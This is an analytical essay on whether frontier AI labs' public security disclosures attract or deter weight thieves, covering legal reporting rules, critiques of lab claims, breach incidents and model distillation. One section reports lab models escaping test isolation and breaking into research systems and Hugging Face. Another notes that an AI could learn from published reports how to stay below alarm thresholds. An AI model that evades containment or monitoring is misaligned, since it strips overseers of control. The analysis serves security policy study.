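An intelligence agency that reads Anthropic's list learns that the company doesn't count on stopping it. This may make the agency more confident of success, but it was probably confident already, given RAND's public doubts about SL5. The list may have been more useful as a hint about method, since it suggests that a skilled insider could get past the ASL-3 controls. Spies would probably know that without reading a company report, though the confirmation might be useful to them.

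The exclusions also make the rest of the claim easier to believe, because a lab that was bluffing would have little reason to admit that states could beat it. A criminal gang that sees the admission may take more seriously the statement that Anthropic is well protected against gangs. So naming excluded attackers might deter some opportunistic thieves while slightly encouraging a few committed ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a theft by a state would be, and on whether the state would have tried anyway, which I think is the safest guess for a frontier lab.

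Anthropic went further in an August 2026 risk report. It wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Opus 4 or beyond, and that no frontier developer met that standard, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The admission might encourage an attack, but it wouldn't divert one to another lab, because a state that believed it would expect the other labs' security to fall short too.

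### What the law requires

A lab that redacts part of what California's SB 53 requires it to publish must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an official could later check what it hid. The state can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the act's $500 million threshold. The fine alone is therefore a small penalty for lying, and the other consequences of being caught would probably hurt the lab more.

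Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they mean to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. They send the full document containing this goal to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their defenses or expose commercial secrets. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

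OpenAI meets both sets of rules with one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said its purpose was to explain how the company's practices align with the new legal requirements. Attackers should read such documents differently from advertisements, because labs have to publish them. Publication alone doesn't signal confidence or reveal whether a lab has a new model; only the contents could.

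### Too little detail, or too much

AI Lab Watch argued in 2025 that the labs' security claims were either too weak to cover hacker groups or too poorly supported to believe. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but didn't say which attackers it could stop. AI Lab Watch guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above SL2. It found Google's SL2 claim entirely credible but considered that level inadequate for the models concerned. It found xAI's claim very implausible, partly because even Google doesn't claim to be that secure.

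AI Lab Watch criticized Anthropic for changing the ASL-3 standard shortly before the company had to meet it. The change excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, which could be a lot of people. An outsider who hacks one of their accounts can do much of what the insider could, so a lab vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

Anthropic says its two-person rule makes the takeover of any single account less likely to expose the weights. A hacker would need to fool or compromise a second person as well. But outsiders can't tell how many systems the rule covers, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. So AI Lab Watch's main complaint is fair, because a poorly protected lab could have written much the same description.

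More description may not fix this. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't simply choose to demonstrate how secure it is. Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed its early ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements, but an attacker learns little from that without a verdict on the finished system.

A dispute in December 2026 shows how hard it is to get such a verdict. The *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" level 3 on RAND's scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) describes both as below level 3. The difference matters because a lab at level 3 should be able to stop organized criminals, which Anthropic had said it could do. Faisal reports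 that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but only Anthropic can grant that access.

Other critics think the labs publish too much. They object to the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering how it gathers evidence of danger, when it escalates a problem and how it responds. The critics argue that people who catch online fraudsters would never publish such a guide, because fraudsters would use it to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm. Regular reports also show what has changed since the last one. These critics worry most that a future AI could learn from the published text how its developers would try to catch it, but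 a human thief could read the reports too.

This argument is much stronger for some defenses than others. A rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights still works when a thief knows about it, and so does a cap on outbound data. But if an alarm sounds after a certain number of unusual requests, a thief who knows the number can stay below it. Similarly, contestants in the SunDEW contest who knew there were traps set off fewer of them. A lab can therefore publish its barriers and withhold its alarm settings, and Anthropic's policy allows the company to redact its public reports for safety.

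Labs already withhold some information because publishing it could encourage misuse. Anthropic did not describe the weapons scenarios it had prioritized, so as not to encourage anyone to attempt them, and Google withheld its own scenarios "to prevent misuse". Neither was talking about network defenses. Anthropic said it summarized many of its security measures because space was short and security professionals already knew them.

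### The incidents, beside the announcements

If security claims attracted thieves, break-ins should tend to follow them. The best-known incidents at AI labs mostly followed something else.

| Date | Incident | What came first | Weights reported taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages | The success of ChatGPT | No |
| March 2026 | Anthropic exposed a draft announcement and some source code | Its own mistakes | No |
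| March 2026 | Hackers breached Mercor, a supplier to several labs | A flaw in widely used software | No |
| April 2026 | Unauthorized users reached Claude Mythos Preview | News of the model's power | No |

The *New York Times* reported the OpenAI intrusion in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. The hacker had copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, and believed the hacker was a private individual. ChatGPT had made the company famous a few months before the intrusion, and no prominent claim about weight security had come before it. Because of the delay in reporting, anyone counting known attacks in 2023 would have missed this one, and there may be others like it.

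The two leaks at Anthropic happened by mistake, without a break-in. In late March 2026 the company left a draft announcement of a powerful new model, Claude Mythos, where outsiders could find it. Days later it accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Security publicity can't have caused either mistake, but the first leak revealed to potential thieves that an unreleased model existed.

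Mercor, which finds experts to help train AI models, was one of many companies affected when attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular free software package. The attackers didn't need to have read anything about a particular lab. Attackers who find a lab too hard to enter might turn to suppliers such as Mercor, so the breach is consistent with displacement, but it is weak evidence of it because the attack hit many companies at once.

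The Mythos Preview incident comes closest to target painting. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model and said it was so good at finding software flaws that only selected organizations could use it. Unauthorized users reportedly got in the same day through a contractor's access. According to Bloomberg, they belonged to an online group interested in unreleased models, and details from the Mercor breach had helped them guess where to find this one. The announcement had already publicized the model's power and made access scarce, but nothing suggests that the users were responding to a claim about how well Anthropic protected its weights.

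They could also use the model but didn't have a copy of it, so Anthropic could shut them out again. Anthropic had written in 2025 that partners must have security controls equivalent to its own. The incident suggests that a contractor can be the easier way in, but it doesn't disprove Anthropic's claim about weight theft.

Four incidents are far too few to measure the effect of publicity. Suppose five labs went two years, or ten lab-years in total, with no known theft of weights. Even if every theft had been discovered, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 thefts per lab per year, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (e^−3). Splitting the labs into those that publicize their security and those that don't leaves even less data for each group. Even if publicity doubled or halved the risk, a record this short would look much the same.

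### Labs' own models as intruders

AI labs' own models carried out some of the most serious break-ins of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during testing. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security" and problems with the models' behavior.

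No outside attacker was involved, so these incidents can't show whether publicity attracts or deters attackers. They do show that an incident can come before a security announcement and prompt it. EconoTimes describes OpenAI's November announcement as a response to the Hugging Face incident. A comparison of labs that announce new security with labs that don't would therefore have the same weakness as the studies of company filings.

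The disclosures may also have changed what attackers believe. OpenAI said publicly that isolated computing environments alone had failed to contain its models. Those models had the large advantage of starting inside the company's network, but an outsider with a similarly capable model might now think a break-in is more likely to succeed.

Two more such reports appeared in early December. On December 2 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. Two days later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers. Together, these reports would lead a foreign intelligence agency to expect more valuable material at the labs and a better chance of stealing it. Neither report came from a lab promoting its own security, and such promotion would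 be unlikely to outweigh them.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can benefit from a rival's model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The copy is usually worse than the original, but the developer needs no access to the original beyond an account. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. OpenAI's security news page, *Security*, lists a post from later that month about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

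Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks, Reuters reported in November 2026. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

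Strong weight security could in principle push a competitor from theft to distillation, but the timing of reported distillation doesn't fit this explanation well. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600, and they had not been planning to steal the weights. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, four months before Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections.

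Cost is a simpler explanation for distilling a model instead of stealing it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens at $15 per million, the answers would have cost about $240,000. That is well below the $1 million to $10 million that RAND allows for an SL3 or SL4 operation, and such an operation may fail. A company that distills must still pay to train its own model, but it runs little risk of prosecution for a break-in.

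Suppose a competitor values a model's weights at 100 and a distilled copy at 40. Trying to steal the weights costs 15 and has a 20% chance of success, while distillation costs 2 and is certain to work. Theft then brings an average profit of 5 and distillation 38, so the competitor distills the model. It doesn't also try to steal the weights, because they would add only another 60 in value, or 12 on average, which is less than the cost of trying. If better security cuts the chance of successful theft to 5%, the competitor still chooses distillation alone.

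Attackers could instead shift from distillation to theft. If the lab blocked fake accounts so well that a distilled copy was worth only 4, distillation would bring a profit of 2, and the competitor would prefer theft at a 20% chance of success but not at 5%. A lab that blocks distillation therefore needs strong weight security more than it did before. The same is true of a lab that keeps its best model unreleased, because outsiders can't query that model to distill it.
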